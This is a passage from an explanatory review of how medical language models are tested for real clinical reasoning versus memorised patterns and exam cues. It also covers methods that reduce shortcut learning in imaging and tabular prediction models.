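Neither edit is enough by itself, because a model that ignores the details passes the librarian test and an unstable model passes the brain-bleed test. A fair score therefore gives credit only when a model answers all three versions correctly. This also makes guessing less useful, since a model that guesses between yes and no would get a single version right half the time but all three only one time in eight.

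Language models can also give different answers to an identical question, so researchers need to repeat the original question several times. If the answer changes in 6% of repeats and in 9% of cases where the patient is given a new job, the new job accounts for only about 3 of those 9 percentage points.

Deciding which facts are irrelevant takes medical judgement. The patient's job doesn't matter in this case, but it would if he were a coal miner with a cough. Changing his age to 59 wouldn't affect the diagnosis, but changing it to 18 would raise doubts about it. A doctor therefore has to check every edit. Many published tests change the answer options or use new questions instead of editing the patient's details, so they test the definition of reasoning less directly.

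### When the right answer is missing

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the distractors, whereas the image tests described earlier replaced them and kept the correct option. A clinician confirmed that the new option was the right choice for 68 of the questions.

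The patient and the medicine had not changed, so a model that had worked out the answer should notice that it was missing and choose the new option. The researchers asked six models to reason step by step through both versions:

| Model | Original | Correct option replaced | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 6 questions |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 18 |
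| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 26 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost the least accuracy. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. DeepSeek-R1's loss is close to what chance could produce. If rewriting the questions turned seven of its right answers wrong and one wrong answer right, for example, an exact test would give p = 0.07. The paper's confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, as if they came from a set of 74 questions, so the question counts are a better guide than the intervals.

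Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar answer patterns, but the new format may be harder for people too. In an ordinary exam, a candidate only has to find the best option listed. Suppose a candidate would choose reassurance if it were listed, with an ultrasound scan as the next best choice. When reassurance is removed, a candidate who worked out the answer before reading the options will notice that it is missing, but one who only compares the options may choose the scan. The study didn't test people on the altered questions, so it can't show how many points doctors would lose.

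The objection does not explain the differences between models, though. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered 63 of the 68 original questions correctly, but DeepSeek-R1 got 57 of the altered ones right and Gemini only 40. The altered questions were evidently still answerable, and the original exam had not revealed a large difference between the two models. Being able to recognise the right answer but not produce it is also a weakness in a clinical model, because patients do not arrive with a list of options.

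That difference may still come from something other than medical reasoning. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, suggest that models avoid rejecting every option. They tested 17 models on three question sets, replacing the correct answer with one of three phrases. On difficult cases from *JAMA*, GPT-5.2 Chat chose the replacement about 50% of the time when it read "None of the Above", 25% when it read "I don't know" and 20% when it read "I need assistance". The cases were the same, so the wording of the replacement must have affected the result.

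Guo and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful makes them less likely to decline, but they did not test this. GPT-5.2 Chat also had to answer with a single token in these runs, so it could not write out its reasoning. Letting models write out their steps raised the rate of "None of the Above" answers by an average of 2 to 9 percentage points, depending on the question set.

The test by Bedi and colleagues also lacked a control. "None of the other answers" was correct in every altered question, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. Adding questions where the same option is wrong would separate models that work out the answer from those that tend to choose or avoid that option. Another solution is to ask for every correct statement in a list, as *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) does for some questions. The model then does not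 have to reject the whole list, and guessing rarely works, since a list of five statements allows 31 possible selections.

### Questions about an invented organ

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, removed real medical knowledge from the test altogether. A physician invented an organ called the Glianorex and wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option exam questions from it, 488 in total. The test also had a French version.

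The tested models averaged 63.8% without seeing the textbooks. They should have scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, as with a question whose image is missing. Two physicians who answered 100 of the English questions each scored 27% and said they had mostly guessed.

Griot and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the answer options without the questions. It scored 46.5%, compared with 70.1% when it had both, so about half of its advantage over guessing came from the options. The rest required the question, and some of it may have come from sensible analogies. The model's written reasoning sometimes applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to an invented one, which occasionally gave the right answer but often gave a wrong one.

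The physicians' low scores show that medical training was little help with these questions, so a model's high score can't be evidence of medical competence. The low scores do not mean that the physicians reason worse than the models.

It is less clear how much this inflates scores on real exams. Language models wrote the Glianorex questions and may have made the correct option sound different from the others in ways that another language model can detect. Griot and colleagues used two different models to guard against the quirks of one, but both could have similar patterns in their writing. They also found that models with higher MedQA scores tended to do better on the Glianorex questions (R² = 0.60). Test-taking skill could explain this, but so could general language ability.

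### Questions built to defeat habitual answers

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 questions that suggest a familiar answer but include a fact that rules it out. The questions are based on the Einstellung effect in psychology, in which a habitual solution can stop someone from seeing a better one.

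One question describes a patient on a blood thinner, which usually points to a brain bleed. But this patient was born without a brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. Another concerns a doubtful blood pressure reading from a patient with amputated limbs. OpenAI's o1 suggested measuring the pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist. In 53 of the questions, one option was to gather more information before acting.

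The questions required only basic medical knowledge, and at least two of three physicians had to consider each one reasonable for a new medical graduate. Five other physicians then took the test and averaged 66%. The best models scored lower, with 52% for DeepSeek-R1, 50% for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 48% for o1.

The physicians also found the questions hard but scored higher than the models, so unfair questions probably don't fully explain the models' errors. Only five physicians took the test, so their average score is uncertain, and they had two hours to finish it, or 72 seconds per question. The researchers wrote the questions to expose habits they expected in language models, so the scores don't measure how often a model would make such errors with ordinary patients.

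To check for faulty questions, Kim and colleagues looked at the 20 that most of the physicians had got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on these, almost the same as on the full test. It was reliably wrong on eight and reliably right on nine, where its explanations appeared to follow the stated constraints that most of the physicians had missed. The questions that were hardest for the physicians were no harder for the model, so it was not simply performing like a less skilled physician.

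Each model answered every question 15 times, and between runs the researchers changed the patient's age by up to ten days, which is irrelevant because none of the patients was a baby. The models' answers were more consistent than their accuracy justified. A model can therefore ignore irrelevant changes and still miss the one fact that should have changed its answer.

The study does not pair each question with a matching version that lacks the catch. If a model gave the same answer whether or not the patient had a brain, that would be direct evidence that it ignored the decisive fact. Without such pairs, an error could also come from missing knowledge or a misread question. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet validated the test as a measure of the Einstellung effect.

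### Cases revealed in stages

A doctor usually learns the facts of a case gradually, and each new fact is in effect a relevant edit to the question. If a woman arrives suddenly short of breath, she might have a clot in the lung, pneumonia, heart failure or asthma, and the list should get shorter as results arrive. A model that answers "clot in the lung" at once may be right, but it had no good reason to exclude the others, and a doctor who relied on it might not order the test that would reveal one of them.

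In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 general-purpose models 29 standard cases in stages. Medical students scored each stage against the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Technology Networks reports that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant information, but that the models did consistently badly at listing the possible diagnoses earlier on. 2 Minute Medicine (2026) describes them as settling on a single answer too soon.

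This is consistent with pattern matching. A complete case resembles published cases in a model's training data, whereas an incomplete one fits several patterns at once. A model might also have learned the alternative diagnoses but omit them because its training favours a definite answer. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* points out that a model can name the correct diagnosis from stored knowledge without considering a full list of alternatives.

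The strongest models in *MEDSYN* were better at listing diagnoses than at choosing one, almost the reverse of what Rao and colleagues found. Scoring may explain part of the conflict, because including the true diagnosis somewhere in a list is much easier than producing the same list as a reference work. The result from Rao and colleagues therefore better supports the claim that a correct final diagnosis can hide weak earlier steps than the claim that models generally cannot list alternatives.

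### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

If a model answers exam questions the way a doctor does, one might expect it to struggle with the same ones. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) tested this without rewriting the questions in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*. They used 839 questions from the January 2026 exams that select Spanish doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists for specialty training. They ran GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with two prompts, for a total of 12 configurations.

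The best configuration answered 94.8% of the questions correctly. For 828 questions, the researchers could compare the share of candidates who answered correctly with the share of configurations that did. The rank correlation between the two shares was 0.40, where 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for candidates and configurations, and 0 would mean no relationship.

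The correlation is low partly because all 12 configurations answered the same 81% of these questions correctly, which leaves little variation in difficulty to compare. To account for this ceiling, the researchers simulated models that had the same kind of ability as people but more of it. The simulation gave an expected correlation of 0.63, so the ceiling alone probably does not explain the result. Every configuration was also right on 147 questions that fewer than half of the candidates answered correctly, whereas the simulation predicted about 51.

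Exam questions have a different order of difficulty for models than for people, so an exam score can't be assumed to measure the same thing in both. This difference does not show that models are matching patterns. A candidate may forget a rare side effect that a model has stored, which makes a question about it hard for the candidate and easy for the model, even if neither has to infer much.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues also checked whether superficial cues revealed the answers. They trained a small classifier with no medical knowledge on three of the exams and tested it on the fourth. It used 11 features, including the length and position of each option, words such as "always", and overlap with the wording of the question. Its accuracy was 34.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. Always choosing the longest option gave 34.6%, so the classifier had learned little beyond that cue.

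These cues are far too weak to explain scores above 90%. The language models were only slightly more accurate on questions the classifier had solved (93.2%) than on the rest (91.7%), and candidates also found the solved questions easier. After adjusting for difficulty, the researchers found no clear link between the cues and the models' success. But a language model may detect subtler cues than these 11, as DeepSeek-V3 apparently did with the Glianorex. Giving the models only the options from the Spanish exams would show how much such cues contribute.

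The study also does not rule out recall. Language models can retain exam questions from their training, as the tests with missing options showed. OpenAI and Anthropic released all these models before the exams took place, so the training data is unlikely to include the exact questions, but it may well include similar ones from earlier years. Rewritten versions of the questions would help test for recall, and the researchers plan to produce some.

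### What written explanations add

A model's explanation can show where its answer went wrong, and sometimes that the question was at fault. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) tested o1 on 1,273 MedQA questions and checked its wrong answers against the source material. For 41% of the wrong answers, the question was at fault because it referred to a missing figure (22%) or was ambiguous (19%).

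That left 37 confirmed failures, which implies about 63 wrong answers in total and an accuracy of about 95%. At least 26 questions, or 2% of the set, were faulty. Liu and colleagues checked only wrong answers, so there may be more faulty questions among those where o1's answer matched the key. A gap of one or two percentage points between leading models on MedQA is therefore weak evidence that one has more medical knowledge.

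Liu and colleagues sorted o1's 37 failures into errors in combining information, choosing a treatment, reaching a diagnosis, and applying basic principles. They applied the same categories to GPT-4.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and found that the models tended to fail in different ways. Two models with the same score could therefore need different corrections. However, 37 failures across four categories give only a rough profile of o1.

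These categories describe what a model wrote, which may differ from how it reached its answer. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into individual features, to find features associated with reasoning. Strengthening these features raised accuracy on MedQA and two other question sets, so they do affect the answers. The written reasoning also became longer, and the extra length may account for some of the improvement.

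Explanations of correct answers are harder to use. García-Hidalgo and colleagues had Claude Opus label 238 explanations that GPT-5.2 gave for correct answers. It classed 59% as factual recall, 35% as clinical reasoning, 5% as elimination of other options, and only one explanation as relying on a test-taking trick. On the doctors' exam alone, it classed 62% as clinical reasoning. These labels suggest that many of the questions need little more than a stored fact. However, no clinician checked the labels, and Claude Sonnet often disagreed with Opus about whether an explanation was faithful to the model's reasoning, which a judge can't determine from the text alone.

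DeepSeek-V3 noted in one explanation for a Glianorex question that highly specific answers are often correct in exams. In another, it preferred the option that looked most like a typical exam answer. Such explanations are good evidence that the model was considering a test-taking trick. But a model can use a cue without mentioning it, so an explanation that mentions no trick is only weak evidence that the model didn't use one.

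Researchers can check a model's explanation by editing the case. If the model recommends a clot-dissolving drug and gives the absence of recent bleeding as a reason, they can add a recent bleed and ask again. If it still recommends the drug, its answer probably did not depend on that reason.

### Results that newer models have overtaken

Language models have improved so much on ordinary exam questions that older findings that they fall short of doctors on such exams are out of date. García-Hidalgo and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3.5 scored about 51% on the Spanish doctors' exam. On the 2026 exam, GPT-5.2 answered 202 of 203 questions correctly, while the average candidate scored 65.3%.

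Bedi and colleagues found the largest losses in models without special training in reasoning, which developers have since replaced. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* noted at the time that newer reasoning models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, might do better. Current models may therefore not show losses of 26 to 38 points. But Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Chat still had trouble rejecting a whole list of options when it had to answer immediately.

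The models that scored below physicians on Kim and colleagues' questions are also old, so that ranking may no longer hold. The Spanish exams give some reason to expect improvement. On 147 of the exam questions (a different set from the earlier 147, though the two overlap), the answer that candidates chose most often was wrong. Candidates averaged 24.4% on these questions, and the 12 configurations averaged 79.5%. Newer models can therefore often avoid wrong answers that are common among people. This is weaker evidence that they can avoid the wrong answers language models tend to choose, which Kim and colleagues targeted.

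Rao and colleagues tested models throughout 2025. The newer reasoning models did better than earlier ones, but epocrates describes the gains as incremental.

The Glianorex result depends less on how new the model is. Because the organ does not exist, a newer model could score 90% without the textbook only by making better use of cues and analogies.

Four of the researchers who worked with Kim have since helped to develop a benchmark that can generate new questions. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* as a round-robin between six frontier models. Models are less likely to have seen new questions in training. But if language models write the questions, these may contain the same sort of cues as the Glianorex questions, so the benchmark would also need a test in which models see only the answer options.

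## What reduces memorisation and shortcut use

Developers who find a shortcut can change the data, the training method, or the model they start from. Much of the evidence on these changes comes from studies in which researchers added or strengthened the shortcut themselves, which lets them remove or reverse it in the test data and measure how far accuracy falls.

### Changing the data

The most direct remedy is to collect data in which the cue does not predict the diagnosis, for example by recruiting the same share of people with the disease at every hospital. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) cites work on COVID-19 radiographs in which selecting images carefully improved results on outside data, even though fewer images remained.

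Once the data are collected, developers can rebalance them by showing the model rare combinations of diagnosis and shortcut more often. Müller and Berens tried this with pleural effusion as the diagnosis and the patient's sex as the shortcut. They picked training radiographs so that 95% showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one, then tested the networks on images where this link was reversed. Rebalancing raised the AUC from 0.46 to 0.84 on the reversed images and from 0.79 to 0.88 on the dataset's standard test images.

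This seems to conflict with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that giving rare groups extra weight does little to help a model that fits every training example. Early stopping may explain the difference. Müller and Berens kept the version of each network with the lowest validation error. The rebalanced networks reached that point after about two passes through the radiographs, probably before they had memorised much. The images also came from a collection of nearly 40,000 patients, so even the rare combinations probably included many different people.

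Müller and Berens also tested methods that separate the network's information about the diagnosis from its information about the cue. The best of these, combined with rebalancing, had an AUC of 0.85 on the reversed radiographs, no real improvement on 0.84. The combination helped more on eye scans with an artificial noise pattern, where the AUC was 0.74 with ordinary training, 0.90 with rebalancing and 0.98 with both. All of these methods need a label for the cue, and a network may switch to another cue when developers suppress the first.

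Developers can also remove the cue from the images. Cropping a radiograph to the lungs removes printed text and most tubes outside them, but it was not enough to prevent shortcut use in the COVID-19 networks that Dhont and colleagues tested.

Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, designed a "lens" that finds and removes small cues without being told what they are. It is a pair of networks placed in front of the classifier. One network decides where to change the image, and the other paints a replacement. For each pixel,

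new value = A × R + (1 − A) × I,

where I is the original value, R is the replacement and A is between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it). The classifier learns to give the right answer while the lens learns to make it fail. A penalty applies when the lens changes more than a set share of the image, so its best strategy is to erase small, highly predictive details.

The researchers added cues to everyday photographs and tested the classifiers on clean ones. A coloured dot that indicated the class lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 28.5%, and the lens restored it to 70.5%. The lens worked less well for a watermark across the whole image, raising accuracy only from 52.4% to 61.0%.

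For chest radiographs, the only evidence comes from saliency maps, in which the highlighted regions moved from text in the corners to areas including the lungs. This evidence is weak because saliency maps can be unreliable. The method also assumes that real features are larger than shortcuts. But a lung nodule or fracture line can be small and highly predictive too, so a lens might erase it.

### Changing the training

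The standard defences against overfitting are weight decay, which penalises large weights, and early stopping, which ends training when results on held-out data stop improving, but neither is designed to prevent shortcuts. A network often learns the shortcut before the core feature, so stopping early can preserve the shortcut. Smaller models do not reliably help either, as the mixed results on model size showed.

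Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, used both defences in all their experiments. They trained networks on 2,914 radiographs to detect a collapsed lung, after planting a cue that was either faint noise across the image or a small square in a random place. The networks still relied heavily on the cue, even though it was equally common in both diagnostic groups in the validation data, which should have helped early stopping to pick a sound model.

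The researchers compared several remedies:

- GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever group the model is currently worst at, and needs a group label for every training image.
- Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the first one's mistakes.
- CutMix replaces a patch of each training image with a patch from another.
- Their own method first trains a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the cue. It then trains a "student" on the rest, with a penalty when the student's predictions differ from the teacher's at several depths of the network.

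The table shows the gap in sensitivity between patients for whom the cue pointed to the right diagnosis and those for whom it pointed to the wrong one. A gap of 0 is ideal. The percentages show how closely the cue followed the diagnosis in training.

| Method | Noise, 95% | Square, 95% | Noise, 75% | Square, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| GroupDRO | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
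| Just Train Twice | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| CutMix | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Teacher and student | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Reweighting helped little when the cue was strong, and CutMix worked only for the square. Boland and colleagues did not tune the rival methods to their data, so better settings might have narrowed the differences.

The teacher also helped on radiographs from another hospital. When the noise matched the diagnosis perfectly in training, an ordinarily trained network had an AUC of 0.46 on these radiographs. The student reached 0.73, about the same as a network trained on clean images (0.74). The teacher was trained on roughly 580 images, 20% of the training set. In a similar experiment on skin lesions, a teacher trained on 56 images still substantially reduced reliance on the cue. But the researchers had planted the cues, so they knew which images were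 clean. A hospital would have to find clean images itself, which is hard if it doesn't know what the cue is.

### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues designed memorisation-aware training to work without labels for the cue. It uses the fact that a memorised exception looks fine in the training results but goes wrong when the model has not trained on it. The method has four steps:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train a network on each, in a way that encourages it to rely on easy cues.
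2. Have each network predict the labels of the half it did not train on, which gives a held-out prediction for every example.
3. Correct these predictions for how often each predicted label goes with each true label.
4. Train the final network, adding the logarithm of the held-out probability to its score for each label before calculating its error.

Step 4 is equivalent to multiplying the final network's probability for each label by the held-out probability, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. This happens only in training, and the network uses its own scores on new patients.

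The invented hospital with 200 patients shows why this works. Scanner X took the scans of 95 patients with the disease and 5 without it. Suppose the networks in step 1 learn only the scanner rule, so the held-out probability of disease is 95% for everyone scanned on X. The final network starts with no opinion and gives each label 50%. After the adjustment:

| Patients scanned on X | Adjusted probability of the true label | Error (−ln of that probability) | Pull on the scores, per patient |
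|---|---|---|---|
| 95 with the disease | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 without it | 5% | 3.00 | 0.95 |

The pull is 1 minus the adjusted probability, and measures how strongly an example changes the network's scores. Each exception has 19 times the pull of an ordinary patient, so the 5 exceptions together have the same pull as the other 95 patients, in the opposite direction (4.75 each way). Learning the scanner rule therefore doesn't reduce the network's error, and the network has to reduce it in some other way, such as by using the lesion. It could still memorise individual patients.

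Bayat and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds and celebrities, not on medical images. The table shows average accuracy, then accuracy on the worst-performing group. AFR is a rival method that retrains only the last layer and gives more weight to badly predicted examples.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3% / 72.6% | 95.6% / 47.2% |
| GroupDRO | 90.2% / 86.5% | 93.1% / 88.3% |
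| Just Train Twice | 93.3% / 86.7% | 88.0% / 81.1% |
| AFR | 94.2% / 90.4% | 91.3% / 82.0% |
| Memorisation-aware training | 90.4% / 88.1% | 92.4% / 90.5% |

Memorisation scores also fell and became similar for common and rare groups. The method was best on CelebA, but AFR did better on Waterbirds and lost less average accuracy there.

All the methods in the table used group labels in the validation data to choose the final model. Without any group labels, memorisation-aware training still reached 88.1% and 89.9% on the worst groups. However, GroupDRO reached 88.1% and 89.1% when it used groups inferred from the same kind of held-out mistakes. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the held-out predictions, and little from how memorisation-aware training uses them. On a set of online comments, also without group labels, memorisation-aware training raised worst-group accuracy by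 only one point, to 68.1%, while GroupDRO with inferred groups reached 72.2%.

The method lowered average accuracy by 6.9 points on Waterbirds and 3.2 on CelebA. Such a drop is expected when a model stops using a cue that works in the collected data. In the invented hospital, switching from the scanner rule to the lesion rule lowers accuracy by about 10 points on an internal test but raises it by far more where scanner and disease are unrelated. The switch is worthwhile if other hospitals will use the model, or if it must keep working when its own hospital replaces a scanner. If the model will only serve one hospital with fixed routines, the 10 points are a real loss, although the scanner rule still misdiagnoses every patient scanned on the machine usually linked to the opposite diagnosis.

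### Ten exceptions among 200 patients

Only 10 of the 200 patients in the invented hospital contradict the scanner rule, and any method that protects the exceptions depends on these 10. To balance the groups by repetition, developers would have to show the model each of their scans 19 times. This repetition would make the scans easy to memorise and add no information about how the disease varies between people.

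Label errors also become more serious. If one of the five people scanned on X and labelled healthy actually has the disease, a fifth of that group's weight falls on a wrong label. Memorisation-aware training can't distinguish a wrong label from a true exception, because the held-out prediction differs from the label in both cases.

Developers also cannot measure precisely whether the remedy worked. If the model is right about 8 of the 10 exceptions in cross-validation, the 95% interval for its accuracy on exceptions runs from about 49% to 94%. If a remedy raises the number of correct answers from 5 to 8 without introducing any errors, an exact test gives p = 0.25. To reach p < 0.05, the remedy would have to correct at least six errors and introduce none. Choosing between methods or settings by their worst-group accuracy is even less reliable, because a validation set with a fifth of the patients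 would contain about two exceptions.

Collecting more patients whose diagnosis is unusual for their scanner would help more than a better algorithm. Adding 30 of these patients would quadruple their number in the dataset, while recruiting 30 patients in the usual way would add only one or two.

### Starting from a pretrained model

A network trained from scratch has to learn from the labelled patients both how to represent an image and which features indicate disease. Pretraining teaches the first without diagnoses. For example, a network can learn to fill in hidden parts of millions of unlabelled scans, which requires it to represent shapes and textures. Developers can then freeze the network and train only a small classifier on its representation. The classifier only has to learn which features indicate disease, so fewer labelled patients may be enough.

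Even when the network is frozen, the small classifier trained on top of it can memorise 200 patients, just as a probe can, so developers still need weight decay or a shorter representation.

Pretraining can also introduce shortcuts. A network that learns to reconstruct scans has to represent whatever is in them, including a scanner's noise or a laboratory's stain. If one of these is correlated with a disease in the pretraining images, the network's representation may combine the two. The correlation can also come from the small dataset itself, as in Carretero and colleagues' experiments with pathology foundation models. Müller and Berens conclude that neither large datasets nor foundation models are guaranteed to reduce shortcut learning.

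One experiment by Boland and colleagues suggests that general pretraining helps, but less than clean medical examples do. They replaced the teacher with a network trained only on everyday photographs. With the randomly placed square, the student's AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.55 for ordinary training and 0.76 with a teacher also trained on clean radiographs.

### Pretrained models for small tables

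TabPFN applies the same idea to tables of measurements, such as age and blood test results. It is a transformer trained on millions of simulated tables. Given a table of patients with known outcomes and a set of new patients, it predicts the new patients' outcomes in one pass, without adjusting its parameters. It learned from the simulated tables which relationships are common, so a few patients may be enough to indicate which of them applies. The first version handled up to 1,000 rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a version from May that handles a million rows and is still trained only on synthetic data.

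TabPFN was pretrained on simulated tables, so it can't have memorised real patients or picked up a hospital's habits at that stage. It can still carry over poor assumptions from those tables. *TabPFN* (2025), a paper on the model's statistical uses, warns that the model may do worse on data unlike them. The model can also use any shortcut in the table the user provides. For example, if the ward column predicts the outcome, the model may rely on that link even if it is temporary, since nothing in the table would show that.

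Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, tested shortcut use by adding a column that followed the outcome in training and reversed direction in testing. On data from 303 heart patients, TabPFN was right 87% of the time after the reversal, compared with 49% for logistic regression. On data about law students, it was right 21% of the time, compared with 56% for a random forest, so TabPFN does not reliably resist shortcuts. The heart result should also be treated with caution, because TabPFN scored 96% on the unaltered heart data, compared with 84% for logistic regression, which is high enough to suggest duplicate records or some other leakage.

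TabPFN's advantage is clearest with very few patients. Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) predicted anaemia in 68,856 children from 16 countries in *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models*. TabPFN had a higher AUC than logistic regression and two tree-based methods when there were fewer than about 200 training cases from a country, but the methods differed little when trained on all the data. In countries left out of training, the AUC was between 0.58 and 0.69 and depended more on the country than on the method.

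Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, found that the foundation model TabPFN had no general advantage over conventional models on larger datasets (788 patients or more). TabPFN beat the best of 12 conventional models in only 2 of 12 tasks, though most differences in AUC were within 0.02. The comparison slightly favours the conventional models, because the researchers chose the best one for each task after seeing the results.

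TabPFN also performs worse when tested at another hospital. In *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model*, its AUC was 0.964 on an internal test, 0.925 on patients from a later period and 0.858 at another hospital. The last figure has a wide 95% interval (0.763 to 0.943) because there were few external patients.

A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong risks. Its predicted risks are calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients given a risk of 20% have the event. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated patients whose true risks were known and compared TabPFN-3.5 (September 2026) with a penalised logistic regression. The two models' predicted risks were about equally accurate in 44 of 48 scenarios. TabPFN's were more accurate in the other four, which each had 200 patients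 and about six events.

Ebrahim also tested the models on real stroke patients. When 80% of patients in the development data had a bad outcome, compared with 55% in the new population, the risks predicted by both TabPFN and logistic regression were wrong by 20 to 22 percentage points on average. Adjusting the predictions on 500 local patients reduced this error to between 1.4 and 2.3 points. Using 100 patients helped less, and made calibration worse in simulations where the population had not changed. A hospital with 200 patients in total would therefore have too few to make this correction reliably.
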